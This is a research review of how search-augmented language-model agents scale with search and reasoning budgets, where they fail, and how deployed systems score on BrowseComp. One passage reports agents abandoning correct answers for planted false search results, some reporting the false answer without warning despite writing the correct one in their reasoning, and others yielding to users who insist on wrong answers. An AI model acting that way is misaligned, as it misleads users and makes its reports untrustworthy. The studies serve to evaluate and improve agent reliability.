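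Size alone doesn't give a model good judgement about when to search. *Over-Searching in Search-Augmented Large Language Models* (Xie, Gopinath and colleagues, 2026) tested nine models, including OpenAI's o4-mini and open models with hundreds of billions of parameters. Half of the questions had no proper answer, such as who won the 2030 World Cup. With search, average accuracy on the answerable questions rose from 55.5% to 68.8%, but the models correctly declined to answer fewer of the unanswerable ones. One small model accounts for more than half of that drop, and the other eight lost only about 2.5 percentage points on average. Still, the larger models did not reliably recognise when a search could not help.

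Small experiments can't settle whether reinforcement learning gives frontier agents new abilities. If a 7-billion-parameter model gains none after training on 200 questions, a much larger model could still gain some from far more training. A direct test would compare versions of an agent from before and after reinforcement learning, giving each hundreds of attempts at the same hard questions with a fixed document collection, and would repeat the comparison over several training runs. Outsiders can do this only if the developer releases both versions.

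## Experiments that vary the search and reasoning budget

Researchers can test whether search overcomes the limits of longer reasoning by giving the same model more computation with and without a search tool. Zhao and colleagues did this with GPT-5 mini on 200 BrowseComp-Plus questions. With search, more computation raised accuracy from 41.2% to 53.0% and cut the hallucination rate from 16.6% to 8.0%. Without search, accuracy did not change when the model used nearly 20 times as many reasoning tokens, and the hallucination rate rose by more than 10 percentage points.

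With search, the larger budget only slightly raised the share of questions the model answered, from 57.8% to 61.0%, but it raised the share of those answers that were correct from 71% to 87%. Unlike a longer closed-book run, a longer run with search can still find new evidence.

The experiment can't show whether longer reasoning or extra searches produced the gain, because the larger budget allows both. It also covers only one model. Treating the two scores as separate samples of 200 questions gives an uncertainty of about 10 points either way on the 11.8-point gain. The true uncertainty is probably smaller because both settings used the same questions.

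### More steps or more thought

Shen, Bai and colleagues (2025), in *Thinking vs. Doing*, compared extra actions with extra thought at similar token costs. Their agent ran on Gemma 3, a Google model with 12 billion parameters, and attempted 62 tasks on WebArena, a set of test websites that includes a shop, a forum and a map. It succeeded 23.8% of the time at the start. They then spent more tokens in three ways:

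- When the agent said it had finished, they asked it to reconsider, and it could go on acting. Success rose to at least 28%.
- They made it think again up to four times before each action. Success levelled off at about 26%.
- They sampled three, five or seven candidate actions at each step and took the majority choice. This used the most tokens and helped least.

Asking the agent to reconsider made it change its action about 25% of the time, compared with 15% when it was given extra thinking. The extra thinking mostly reordered subtasks. In one case, the agent realised that a page only displayed an address it was supposed to change, and went back to edit the address.

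The gain amounts to about three tasks, so its size is uncertain. Asking the agent to reconsider too many times lowered success, because it sometimes replaced a right answer with a wrong one. Most of these tasks involve operating a website, which only partly resembles searching for facts.

*MiroThinker* (MiroMind team, 2025) makes a stronger claim about much longer runs. Its agent can make up to 600 tool calls per question, while earlier open agents made fewer than 100. The team reports that accuracy rises predictably with the number of calls, an effect it names "interactive scaling". As evidence, the team compares a 30-billion-parameter model before and after reinforcement learning. After training, the model made many more calls and scored 8 to 10 points higher on average across four benchmarks.

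The extra calls may not have caused the whole gain, because reinforcement learning may also have improved the model's queries and its reading of the results. The team acknowledges that some of the extra calls added little. Limiting the same trained model to 50, 100, 200 and 600 calls would be a better test of their effect.

*MiroThinker-1.7 & H1* (Bai, Bing and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up from the same team, argues that more steps do not reliably help. Across five benchmarks, a newer model scored 16.7% higher in relative terms than its same-size predecessor while taking 43% fewer rounds. The paper attributes this to training that made each step more reliable. This comparison also involves two different models, so it can't show how extra steps would affect either one.

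### A higher limit doesn't mean more searching

Agents often leave a larger budget unused. *InteractComp* (2025) gave agents ambiguous questions that they could resolve only by gathering more information, and raised the limit from 5 rounds of interaction to 20. GPT-5's average use rose only from 1.14 rounds to 1.90. Its accuracy rose from 14% to 20%, or three more correct answers on a 50-question sample. Claude Sonnet 4 reached an average of only 0.78 rounds.

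*Budget-Aware Tool Use Enables Effective Agent Scaling* (2025) reports the same problem in web search agents. Raising the limit on tool calls did not improve their performance, which soon levelled off. Larger budgets did help when a small add-on continually showed the agent how much of its budget remained. So when performance levels off, the agent may have stopped searching early, and more searches might still have helped.

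### Where the gains flatten

*Thinker* (2025) splits a question into sub-problems and limits the number of searches for each. With a 7-billion-parameter model, accuracy fell considerably when the limit was one search but was stable at two or more. The limit made little difference on questions that need only one fact.

Harder tasks continue to benefit at larger budgets. *Evaluating Test-Time Scaling of General LLM Agents* (2026) tests the same questions at increasing context budgets and defines the plateau as the point where further gains stop being statistically significant. Qwen3-235B, an open model with 235 billion parameters, plateaued at 112,000 tokens on search tasks. With more test questions, smaller gains would count as significant and the plateau would move to a larger budget.

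Thinking between tool calls follows a similar curve. In *DeepTool* (2026), which covers tool use in general, increasing the thinking budget per step helped less and less as the budget grew, and the gains ended sooner on easier datasets. A very small budget could be worse than none because it cut the reasoning short.

Bai and colleagues tested the largest budgets. Their system, MiroThinker-H1, has a checker that reviews all the evidence behind an answer and triggers more work if the evidence is insufficient. On BrowseComp, the ordinary agent scored 74.0%. H1 scored 85.9% at 16 times the base computation and 88.2% at 64 times. Accuracy was still rising, but the last fourfold increase in computation removed only about one error in six.

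A second checker reviews individual steps and prompts the agent to consider alternatives to its first idea. On 295 hard BrowseComp questions, it raised accuracy from 32.1% to 58.5% and cut the average number of steps from 1,185 to 211. These figures probably overstate the checker's benefit, because the team selected questions that the ordinary agent often failed. The number of steps also fell partly because more attempts succeeded. An agent that reached its turn limit could start again up to five times, so failed attempts used far more steps than successful ones.

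### Questions with misleading search results

The best-known evidence against scaling comes from *SEALQA* (Pham, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025), which tests models on questions for which a web search returns conflicting, outdated or unhelpful pages. The hardest set, SEAL-0, has 111 questions that several older models, including GPT-4.1, failed on all 10 to 15 attempts, with and without browsing. SEAL-Hard has 254 questions, including those 111.

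One question was which two countries share the longest continuous border, and the reference answer was Kazakhstan and Russia. GPT-5, at high effort and with a search tool, answered Canada and the United States without searching, on the grounds that the fact was too stable to need looking up.

The table shows accuracy with and without search. Some models used ChatGPT's built-in search, while others received Google results pasted into the prompt.

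| Model | Type of search | SEAL-0, no search | SEAL-0, search | SEAL-Hard, no search | SEAL-Hard, search |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | Built-in | 15.3% | 43.2% | 37.8% | 63.8% |
| GPT-5 mini | Built-in | 6.3% | 41.4% | 16.9% | 60.2% |
| GPT-4.1 | Built-in | 0.0% | 0.0% | 15.0% | 20.5% |
| gpt-oss-120b | Pasted | 0.9% | 7.2% | 10.6% | 16.9% |
| Qwen3-235B | Pasted | 0.0% | 5.4% | 4.3% | 11.4% |
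| o3-mini | Pasted | 3.6% | 1.8% | 12.6% | 14.2% |
| DeepSeek R1 | Pasted | 5.4% | 1.8% | 22.4% | 11.0% |

GPT-4.1's zeros on SEAL-0 follow from how the team chose the questions. GPT-5 and DeepSeek R1 differ in both ability and search method, so the table can't show that R1 is worse at handling bad results. GPT-4.1 provides the best evidence of the search method's effect because the team tested it with both methods on SEAL-Hard. It scored 20.5% with built-in search and 14.6% with pasted search results, slightly below its 15.0% without search.

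R1's losses were mostly on questions it could already answer. On SEAL-Hard questions whose answers date from before 2024, its accuracy fell from 35.6% to 14.8%, while on those from 2025 it rose from zero to 5.4%. The pasted pages seem to have overridden correct answers that R1 had learned in training. A later release of R1 lost only about 4 points overall, so the halving isn't necessarily typical of reasoning models.

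Pham and colleagues also varied reasoning effort on SEAL-0. At low, medium and high effort, o3 scored 11.7%, 17.1% and 14.4%, o4-mini scored 6.3%, 5.4% and 4.5%, and o3-mini scored 1.8%, 2.7% and 1.8%. They suggest that longer chains amplify misleading text from the search results. But the differences amount to only a few questions, since o3 got 13, 19 and 16 right and o4-mini got 7, 6 and 5. Counts this small don't show that more effort does harm, and a real gain of several points could go undetected. o3-mini could use the extra effort only to reason more about the same pasted pages.

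The LongSEAL variant gives clearer evidence that irrelevant text does harm. It pairs each question with one useful document and many misleading ones. When the useful document came first, GPT-4o mini answered 24.0% of questions correctly with 12 misleading documents and 3.9% with 30. GPT-4.1 mini's accuracy fell only from 32.7% to 29.5%. An agent that keeps searching without finding new evidence similarly fills its context with unhelpful text, which some models tolerate far better than others.

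Noise is only part of the difficulty. Even when given only the useful document, GPT-4.1 answered 48.0% of the SEAL-Hard questions correctly, and o3-mini answered 56.7%.

GPT-5's gain from search may also be inflated. Pham and colleagues tested it after publishing the questions and answers online, and they could not stop it from finding them. GPT-5's training data ends in September 2024, before they were published, so this affects its score with search much more than its score without search.

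Bai and colleagues still got high scores on SEAL-0 after blocking the sites known to host the answers. Their ordinary agent scored 53.0% and H1 scored 61.3%, each averaged over eight runs. Extra computation can therefore help even on SEAL-0, at least when it is used to check evidence and try again.

### Several runs and a vote

A system can also spend a larger budget on several separate runs and then choose among their answers. Kook, So and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Beyond Confidence* with five models on four benchmarks, using eight runs per question. Across the 20 model-benchmark combinations, a simple majority vote scored 6.7 points higher on average than a single run.

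Closed-book voting improved accuracy much less in Zhao and colleagues' experiments. The two studies used different models and questions, but a plausible reason for the difference is that closed-book chains all draw on the same weights, whereas separate search runs can return different documents. With Tongyi DeepResearch on BrowseComp-Plus, correct runs found 94% of the gold documents on average, and wrong runs found only 31%.

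One established voting method gives more weight to runs in which the model is more confident, as measured by the probabilities of the tokens it writes. Kook and colleagues show that this works badly for search agents, because a model that copies a name from a page in its context gives that name a high probability whether or not it is correct. In the median run, 93% of the content tokens also appeared in the retrieved documents, so right and wrong runs looked almost equally confident.

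Their alternative compares each run's answer with the documents it retrieved. If P is the set of words in the written answer and d is a retrieved document, the weight of the run is

w = max over d of (words of P that appear in d) / (words in P).

Suppose two of eight runs answer "American" to the *Levity* question, each with a weight of 0.90, two answer "Canadian", each with a weight of 0.82, and the other four all give different answers. A majority vote ties at two each, but "American" wins the weighted vote by 1.80 to 1.64.

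With Tongyi DeepResearch on all 830 BrowseComp-Plus questions, the results were:

| Method | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Single run (average) | 51.6% |
| Majority of eight runs | 62.0% |
| Vote weighted by confidence | 65.7% |
| Vote weighted by agreement with retrieved text | 71.1% |
| At least one of eight runs correct | 74.2% |

The rise from 51.6% to 62.0% comes from the extra runs. The further rise to 71.1% comes from the voting rule, which requires no more runs and almost no computation. Most of its advantage over confidence voting was on 122 questions that only one or two of the eight runs got right. On those questions, it chose the right answer 84.4% of the time, compared with 49.2% for confidence voting. Correct runs had weights only 0.08 higher on average than wrong ones, so the method probably works mainly by breaking near-ties among scattered answers, as in the example.

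This was one of its best results. Across the 20 combinations, the weighted vote beat a majority vote by a median of about 2.4 points. Most of the combinations used a test with 150 questions or fewer, so one question was worth at least 0.7 points. The weighted vote still scored an average of 8.3 points below a perfect choice among the eight runs.

The method measures agreement with documents, which can be wrong or irrelevant. In 24 of the 26 cases where it failed to select a correct run, it selected one that had retrieved pages on the right topic but reached the wrong conclusion. It also cannot detect whether a run's own evidence supports its answer. When the researchers swapped documents between runs on the same question, correct answers kept their full advantage over wrong ones. The weight therefore seems to measure how well an answer fits the evidence from all the runs.

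### Tasks where tools don't help

*TIDE-Bench* (Li, Song and colleagues, 2026) compared eight systems with and without tools on the same questions. Search raised average accuracy by 25.9 points on SimpleQA but only 4.1 on HotpotQA, and lowered it by 7.4 on SQuAD v2, where the model must recognise that some questions have no answer. In mathematics, where the tool was code execution, average accuracy stayed about the same or fell slightly.

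The averages conceal large differences between models. A Search-R1 model trained on HotpotQA gained 23.2 points on that dataset with search. The other seven systems gained only about 1.4 points on average, and GPT-5 and GPT-5.4 lost 6.4 and 9.2. The same Search-R1 model lost 32.6 points on SQuAD v2, more than half of the total loss across systems on that dataset. GPT-5.4 also did worse with search on SimpleQA, falling from 46.2% to 40.4%.

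For HotpotQA and SQuAD v2, Li and colleagues kept 500 questions that a small Qwen3 model had found hardest without tools. This choice may favour tools, yet search still added little or did harm on these sets, which makes the result more convincing. On SQuAD v2, they suggest that retrieved passages make it harder for the model to recognise that a question has no answer. That fits the earlier finding that models with search decline fewer unanswerable questions.

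### Why the experiments disagree

Much of the disagreement comes from whether further searching can reach the evidence, since a larger budget is a poor substitute for documents that the agent can find and read. BrowseComp-Plus guarantees that the evidence is in the corpus, while SealQA uses questions for which search engines return poor results. *OfficeQA Pro* (Databricks AI Research, 2026) tests models on 133 questions about nearly a century of US Treasury bulletins. Leading models answered less than 5% correctly from memory and less than 12% with web access. When given the bulletins, they averaged 34.1%. Giving agents a version with cleanly extracted text and tables raised scores by a further 16.1% in relative terms.

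The benefit of search also depends on how well the model searches. On SEAL-0, GPT-5 mini gained 35 points from search, while o3-mini, which could not choose its own queries, lost about 2. A model that controls its searches can use a larger budget to discard a bad page and query again, which a model reading a fixed set of pages cannot do.

The experiments also start from different budgets. Going from one search to two per sub-problem can supply a missing link in a chain of facts, while going from 16 to 64 times the base computation mostly gives the system more attempts at questions it has already failed. Both results can be right, but results from one range are weak evidence about the other. The 2025 results on reasoning effort are harder to compare because "low" and "high" are settings chosen by the developer and don't correspond to a fixed number of searches.

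### Comparisons at equal cost

Most of these experiments measure the gain from a larger budget, but not whether spending the same amount differently would have produced a larger gain. Shen and colleagues' small comparison of actions with thought is an exception. *Budget-Aware Tool Use Enables Effective Agent Scaling* combines tokens and tool calls into a single cost measure and reports that budget-aware agents are more accurate at the same cost. Kook and colleagues found that their vote over four runs matched confidence voting over eight, at 65.9% and 65.7%, so it needed half as many runs. In TIDE-Bench, using tools increased token use most on HotpotQA, for a small gain.

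The number of searches alone can be a misleading measure of compute. Suppose each result adds 1,000 tokens and the model rereads its whole context after every search. One run with 80 searches then processes about 3.2 million tokens of results, while eight runs of 10 searches together process 440,000. If the long run keeps only the latest five results, as MiroThinker does, its total falls to 390,000. Storing earlier computation also reduces the compute needed for rereading. Whether one deep run uses more compute than several short ones therefore depends on how the system manages its context.

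None of these studies compares one deep run with several short runs on the same questions and with the same total budget. Taking a majority vote over eight runs added 10.4 points for Tongyi DeepResearch, but one run with eight times the budget might have added more or less. H1's results don't show which approach works better either, because H1 uses its extra computation for a combination of checking, continuing and starting again.

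## Step-by-step studies of where search agents fail

An accuracy score doesn't show where in a rollout an agent went wrong. On BrowseComp-Plus, a program can locate the failure by comparing each search's results with the annotators' labels. A wrong answer counts as a retrieval gap if no search returned a gold document (one that contains the answer), and as a utilization gap if at least one did.

### Six agents with the same search tools

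In August 2026, Liu, Mao and colleagues applied this method to six open-weight agents in *Diagnosing Search Behavior and Failure Modes in Long-Horizon Search Agents*. Each agent attempted all 830 questions with the same dense retriever, which returned five results per query. The agent could open any result in full. A run ended after 128 turns or 150 minutes if the agent had not answered by then.

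| Agent | Accuracy | Gold documents found | Runs without an answer | Median searches | Median context (tokens) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM 5.1 | 74.1% | 78.7% | 9.8% | 14 | 52,000 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 69.2% | 78.2% | 16.5% | 22 | 68,000 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 68.6% | 75.4% | 0.7% | 21 | 72,000 |
| Qwen3.5-35B | 55.2% | 63.0% | 1.3% | 19 | 66,000 |
| Tongyi DeepResearch | 52.2% | 64.2% | 38.0% | 30 | 84,000 |
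| gpt-oss-120b | 38.0% | 52.0% | 12.8% | 33 | 86,000 |

The most accurate agent typically made 14 searches and the least accurate made 33. Across the six agents, accuracy had a correlation of 0.99 with evidence recall after 25 searches, but only 0.16 with the average length of the final context.

Six agents are too few to generalize from. With six points, a correlation of 0.16 has a 95% confidence interval of about −0.75 to 0.86. Liu and colleagues resampled the questions and also left out one agent at a time, and the correlation with recall stayed at or above 0.96. The pattern therefore doesn't depend on any single agent, but it may not hold for agents outside the six. The models also differ in size and training. A stronger model may both write better queries and read the results better, so accuracy and recall could rise together even if recall explained only part of the gain in accuracy.

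### Comparisons on the same question

Comparing agents on the same question controls for its difficulty. On the 366 questions where only some agents found a gold document, those that found one answered correctly 73.8% of the time, and the others 2.2%. Memory and further reasoning almost never made up for the missing document. Differences in recall accounted for 56% to 60% of each stronger agent's lead over gpt-oss-120b, and other abilities accounted for the rest.

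This still doesn't prove that the agent got the right answer from the document. An agent that already suspects the answer can put it in a query, which makes the query more likely to return a gold document.

When agents disagreed on a question, the ones that got it right had made 14 fewer searches on average. The extra searches didn't necessarily do harm. Across different questions, longer runs fail more often partly because harder questions take longer. Even on a single question, failed runs tend to be longer because an agent usually searches until it finds the answer. Suppose each search has a 10% chance of finding the answer, and the agent stops when it succeeds or after 30 searches. About 96% of runs succeed, after an average of 8.7 searches, while every failed run has 30, even though each search improved the agent's chances.

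Liu and colleagues repeated the comparison on the open web with four of the agents and 200 BrowseComp questions. Accuracy again correlated strongly with the evidence gathered (r = 0.99) and hardly at all with the number of tool calls (r = 0.12). GLM 5.1 scored 64.0% with about 65 calls per question, and DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 61.5% with 81. With only four agents, these correlations are even less reliable than the earlier ones. The open web also has no list of relevant documents, so a language model had to judge whether the facts an agent had gathered were sufficient.

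### Retrieval gaps, utilization gaps and full contexts

Retrieval gaps made up 52% to 64% of errors for five of the agents and 48% for Kimi K2.6. In most of these cases the agent had found no evidence documents, which suggests it was searching in the wrong direction from the start.

One question asked for the state bird of a US state and gave clues about the state's border, its population growth and the tallest buildings in its capital. GLM 5.1 misread the clue about the border, settled on Uttarakhand in India and answered with a Himalayan bird. Kimi K2.6 went through candidate states until it reached Idaho, whose bird is the mountain bluebird. GLM 5.1 made 38 searches and Kimi K2.6 made 37.

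The utilization gap is broader than its name suggests. A run falls into it if a gold document appeared anywhere in the search results, even if the agent saw only a snippet, or if the agent found one gold document but needed another. For gpt-oss-120b, 43% of utilization gaps were runs that found only some of the gold documents. Some questions are also hard to answer even with all the evidence documents. GPT-4o got 87.5% right when the researchers gave it all of them.

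Liu and colleagues suggest that fixing the formatting could correct up to a fifth of some agents' wrong answers, because those answers closely resemble the reference answers. This estimate is probably too high, since their similarity measure would count "1986" as a badly formatted version of "1987".

Tongyi DeepResearch gave no answer to 38.0% of the questions, almost always because its context was full. Excluding these runs lowers the share of retrieval gaps among its errors from 56.9% to 39.0%. This implies that about 61% of the unfinished runs had not found a gold document, so a larger context might not have helped them. The others, about 15% of all questions, had found one but ran out of room before answering. The other agents also did worse than usual on the questions that filled Tongyi's context, so the overflow was partly due to harder questions.

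Search results took up 66% to 85% of the agents' contexts, while documents they opened took up 2% to 16%. Removing old result lists would therefore free far more space than opening fewer pages.

### Better retrieval as a remedy

All six agents used the same retriever, so the differences in how many gold documents they found must come from their queries. The retriever also matters, since GPT-5 scored 14 points higher on this benchmark with a dense retriever than with BM25. *AgentIR* (2026) proposes a retriever that takes the agent's reasoning as input along with its query. In its example, a conventional retriever treats a query as a search for video game studios, an interpretation the agent's reasoning would have ruled out.

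Returning more documents helped much less in *Can Search Agents Correct Their Own Errors?* (Pagadala, Rao and Ganguly, 2026), which tested two agents on 100 BrowseComp-Plus questions with a wrong guess already in the conversation. Showing 20 results per search instead of five raised the share of gold documents found by 8.6 points, but raised accuracy by only 0.5 points, give or take about 5.5.

They also intervened on about 25 questions. When they placed a gold page at the top of the first result list, the agents often didn't open it. Compared with adding an irrelevant passage to the context, adding the decisive passage raised accuracy by 51.0 points for Qwen3.5 and 22.4 points for Nemotron, a model from Nvidia. Even with the decisive passage in its context, Nemotron used up its searches and gave no answer in 19 of 51 runs.

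### Useful evidence comes early or not at all

Between 77.5% and 93.6% of searches in the six-agent study added no new evidence. After five searches, GLM 5.1 had found a gold document on 51.9% of questions and Tongyi DeepResearch on 28.8%. After 25 searches, every agent was within 4 to 10 percentage points of its final share. Wrong runs were about two to three times as long as correct ones, but they found their last new piece of evidence only slightly later, so most of the extra length added no new evidence.

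Selection explains part of this pattern, because the runs still going at the 25th search are mostly those that have failed so far, often on hard questions. Later searches did find the first gold document for 4% to 10% of questions.

Liu and colleagues estimate that a limit of 20 searches would keep 86% to 92% of each agent's correct answers. They count a correct answer as kept if the full run found its first gold document by the 20th search, or succeeded without ever finding one. This is an upper bound on the share kept, because it assumes that stopping the agent early wouldn't change its answer. An agent may find a gold document on its 12th search but not recognise the answer until its 25th search rules out a rival. Total accuracy could still be higher than this bound implies, because a limit could also rescue some of the runs that found the evidence and then filled their context.

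### Papers that agents see but don't inspect

*Where Scientific Search Agents Fail* (Li and Zhao, September 2026) audits scientific search and separates two cases that a utilization gap combines. Li and Zhao gave an agent 540 questions that each describe one research paper. They recorded whether the right paper appeared in a result list and whether the agent then searched inside it for evidence. In one condition, they told the agent to use the whole question as its query, and in another, it wrote short keyword queries. A third condition, "read-first", added a rule to the keyword condition that the agent had to inspect a paper after each search before it could search again or answer.

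| Outcome (number of questions) | Whole question | Keywords | Read-first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 96 | 133 | 133 |
| Wrong, paper never shown | 333 | 64 | 62 |
| Wrong, paper shown but not inspected | 67 | 277 | 273 |
| Wrong, paper inspected | 44 | 66 | 71 |

Keyword queries largely solved the problem of finding the paper, but most of the failures moved to the next stage, and accuracy rose only from 17.8% to 24.6%. By the six-agent study's rule, retrieval gaps would make up 75% of errors with whole-question queries and 16% with keywords. The balance between the two gaps therefore depends on the search set-up as well as the agent, and also on how many results the agent sees. Here a list could contain up to 200 papers, so "shown" is a much weaker condition than appearing among five results. Even when the right paper first appeared in the top five, in 47% of cases the agent never inspected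 it.

The read-first rule didn't help overall. The agent made 27% more inspections, but it inspected the right paper on only 199 questions, compared with 191 without the rule. The rule forced 1,720 inspections, and 22 of them were of the right paper. Sixty answers changed from wrong to right, and another 60 changed from right to wrong. Li and Zhao ran each condition only once, so many of these changes could be random variation between runs.

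Their collection was also unusually favourable, since about half of its full-text papers were correct answers to questions in the wider benchmark. They used 77 of the questions to design the experiment, and their records don't show whether every condition used exactly the same model.

### Long contexts and dead ends

An agent's earlier results stay in its context and can affect what it does next. In *Diagnosing and Mitigating Context Rot in Long-horizon Search*, Xia, Wang and colleagues (2026) studied how runs end in four large open models. As runs got longer, the models increasingly gave up or gave wrong answers that they described as uncertain in their reasoning, well before the context was full. These endings were also common when a model failed questions it usually answered correctly, so question difficulty doesn't fully explain them. Asking the models to continue hardly helped. For GLM-4.7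 on BrowseComp, it reduced the share of runs ending this way only from 58.2% to 57.8%.

Changing the context had a much larger effect. The table shows GLM-4.7's results on 100 BrowseComp questions, averaged over five runs with a limit of 100 turns.

| Context | Accuracy | Tool calls | Gave up, or wrong and uncertain | No answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full history | 33.8% | 27.7 | 58.2% | 0.0% |
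| Summary at 32,000 tokens | 49.0% | 62.8 | 1.4% | 41.6% |
| Tool results from the latest three turns only | 42.0% | 50.3 | 39.0% | 5.8% |
| Sub-agents that report summaries | 44.0% | 65.8 | 3.8% | 42.6% |

Every row uses the same questions, so question difficulty can't explain the differences. The improved agents searched about twice as much, which is further evidence against the idea that searching makes long runs fail. But the experiment doesn't separate the benefit of a cleaner context from that of extra searches, and many runs with summaries used all 100 turns without answering.

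The best method also varied. On BrowseComp-Plus, keeping only the latest results raised GLM-4.7 from 65.6% to 80.2%, more than summaries did. Averaged over three benchmarks, sub-agents were the best of seven methods for a large Qwen3.5 model and the worst for GLM-4.7. *LexiHorizon* (2026) applies a similar limit on old tool results during training as well. It reports that the agent then made more tool calls, while its 95th-percentile context length fell by 76.6%.

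Xiao and Yu (2026), in *Cognitive Bias Signatures in Search-Equipped LLM Agents*, tested whether failed searches affect an agent beyond adding length to its context. They built small fictional worlds of 19 to 29 short documents and started some runs with ten searches along a path that led nowhere. Other runs started with ten irrelevant searches of about the same total length. Qwen3-Next always reached the productive path when it started with no search history, 87% of the time after the irrelevant searches, and only 23.5% of the time after the dead end. Seven other models showed smaller effects, of 4 to 17 percentage points, and one showed none.

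This is controlled evidence that failed searches can make later ones worse. The harm comes from leaving the failed searches in the context, so summarizing them or starting with a fresh context could fix it without reducing the number of searches.

### When retrieved text and memory disagree

Search can also replace a correct answer with a wrong one. Yang, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Agents' Overreliance on Unreliable Tools*, let 14 models search the web and rewrote the results to contain a plausible wrong answer. The models adopted the wrong answer on 56.4% of the questions they had answered correctly without tools. For example, all 14 correctly named Laika as the first animal to orbit the Earth, but several changed their answer to Albert II after the search. Four frontier models tested on a smaller set gave up correct answers 33% to 40% of the time.

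The models gave up correct answers more than half the time even on facts that never change, where outdated memory is not a reason to defer to search results. Some wrote the correct answer in their reasoning and still reported the false one without a warning. Telling the models to verify results reduced the problem and largely preserved accuracy when the results were correct. Labelling a source as unreliable helped somewhat, and the additional training Yang and colleagues tried helped little. *EchoSpec* (2026) proposes training on corpora that repeat misleading claims, with a reward that penalises wrong guesses.

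The opposite error is sticking with a wrong answer despite good evidence. Pagadala and colleagues gave models passages containing the correct answer, with or without the model's earlier wrong answer in the conversation. A confident wrong answer earlier in the conversation lowered Nemotron's accuracy by 16.1 points. When a user insisted on the wrong answer, accuracy fell by 32.9 points for Nemotron and 12.6 for gpt-oss-120b, which declined to answer more often than it repeated the error.

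A wrong belief can also affect what an agent searches for. In Xiao and Yu's fictional worlds, a user's tentative wrong guess lowered the accuracy of GPT-5.6 Luna by 43.5 points, mainly because its searches returned evidence against the guess less often. MiniMax M2.5 still found that evidence and usually opened it, but often kept the wrong answer. Three Claude models showed no detectable loss of accuracy.

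Telling agents to look for evidence against the leading answer raised GLM-5's accuracy by 30.1 points but lowered MiniMax's by 10.5, even though MiniMax opened more of the opposing documents. Making an agent read opposing evidence therefore isn't always enough to improve its accuracy.

When the available evidence can't resolve a conflict, an agent should say so. Sun, Jiménez Gutiérrez and colleagues (2026), in *Accurate but Not Humble*, tested a short instruction telling agents to name unresolved conflicts. For an agent running on GPT-5, the share of wrong answers that expressed uncertainty rose from 1.6% to 60.7% on one set of complex questions, but accuracy fell from 30.1% to 23.2%. Most of the other agents they tested showed the same trade-off.

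### Stopping too late or too early

Zhang, Wan and colleagues (2026) studied late stopping in *Judged Useless, Queried Anyway* by giving agents HotpotQA questions and a search tool that sometimes returned unrelated paragraphs. When asked, the models called the results of a broken tool useless 97% to 100% of the time. Yet after judging five results in a row useless, five of the seven agents stopped to answer on at most 7% of questions. Claude Haiku 4.5 reached this point on 284 questions and stopped to answer on only one. When forced to answer at that point, it got 114 right from memory and what it had already found.

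Telling the agents about their budget changed when they stopped but not why. Small models with a limit of eight actions tended to answer on the eighth, and with a limit of 16 they waited until the 16th without improving their results. A rule requiring agents to answer after five consecutive results they had judged useless worked only partly when it was written into the prompt. It improved results more reliably when the surrounding program enforced it by allowing only an answer at that point. Across several patterns of tool failure, enforcing the rule raised average success by 2.6 to 9.7 points for five models.

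Zhang and colleagues chose the threshold of five for tools that recover after at most three failures, so the threshold might cut off a search that needs longer. Their questions also suit the remedy, because models can answer many HotpotQA questions from memory. On BrowseComp-Plus questions where other agents found a gold document, agents that found none were right only 2.2% of the time. Stopping those agents earlier would save searches but produce few correct answers, unless they used the saved effort to try a different approach.

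Other agents stop too soon. *DoGBench* (2026) cites a finding from the SeekBench benchmark that search agents trained by reinforcement learning answered before they had enough evidence in 76.5% of runs. Outcome rewards may encourage this because they give full credit for a lucky early answer. *Self-Assessment Reinforcement Learning for Search-State Awareness in Retrieval-Augmented Large Language Models* (2026) trains a model to recognise when its evidence is insufficient. As training went on, the model's queries became more varied and it found more of the relevant documents, while two comparison methods sent fewer distinct queries.

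A fixed limit on searches can't correct both errors, since a lower limit makes early stopping worse and a higher one allows more redundant searches. *HALT* (2026) instead stops an agent when the retrieved evidence covers each step of the question. This reduced redundant searches and largely preserved accuracy in models with 3 to 7 billion parameters, though the effect was small for the largest of them. Before searching, the method has to list the claims it will check, so it is better suited to questions like the one about *Levity*, where the director and the nationality are separate steps, than to open-ended questions where the agent discovers what it needs along the way.

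## Measurements of deployed search systems

Most people who use a search agent use a commercial product, and outsiders usually can't record its searches or label its evidence. Developers publish test scores when they release a model, often in a document called a system card. Journalists and academics check samples of the products' answers. These scores and checks cover systems far more capable than those in the training experiments, but with much less control over what varies.

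### What OpenAI reported in 2025

OpenAI released Deep Research in February 2025. It is an agent built on a version of o3 that browses for 5 to 30 minutes and writes a report with citations. It scored 26.6% on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard academic questions, while o1 scored 9.1%. The 17.5-point lead doesn't isolate the effect of search, because Deep Research could also run Python code and used a newer model with its own training.

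Two months later, *BrowseComp* (Wei, Sun and colleagues, 2025) introduced a test of the same name. GPT-4o scored 0.6% without browsing and 1.9% with it. OpenAI's o1, which could not browse, scored 9.9%, and Deep Research scored 51.5%. Browsing barely helped GPT-4o because it couldn't plan a long search, and o1 could find some answers by reasoning from memory. Deep Research had an extra advantage because its training data included material meant to teach this kind of task.

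The same paper includes a curve that shaped expectations for search agents. It shows that the accuracy of an early version of Deep Research, run at several levels of browsing effort, rose smoothly with the computation used. Choosing among 64 attempts raised accuracy further. Because the curve comes from one system, it is better evidence of how computation budgets affect accuracy than a comparison between products would be. However, it combines additional searching, reading and reasoning in a single measure of effort.

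### BrowseComp scores since then

OpenAI's ChatGPT Agent had the highest score, 68.9%, in Wizwand's *Web Browsing and Navigation on BrowseComp* as of November 2025. By February 2026, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6 reported more than 80%. Anthropic published scores for the smaller Claude Sonnet 4.6 in the same format, and All Things How gives the token budget for two of the Opus runs.

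| System | BrowseComp score | Set-up |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Deep Research | 51.5% | Research agent |
| GPT-5 | 54.9% | High effort |
| ChatGPT Agent | 68.9% | Research agent |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 74.0% | One agent |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 82.1% | Several agents |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 83.7% | One agent, 10 million tokens |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 86.6% | Several agents |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 79.3% | 10 million tokens |

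Ten million tokens for one question is roughly 7.5 million words, or several dozen long novels. Using that many tokens is practical for a benchmark but not for most users' questions, so these scores better reflect what a system can do than what a typical user gets.

Using several agents added 8.1 points for Sonnet 4.6 but only 2.8 for Opus 4.6. Part of the gain may come from higher spending. On a coding test, Anthropic found that teams of agents reached a given score faster than a single agent but at a higher cost.

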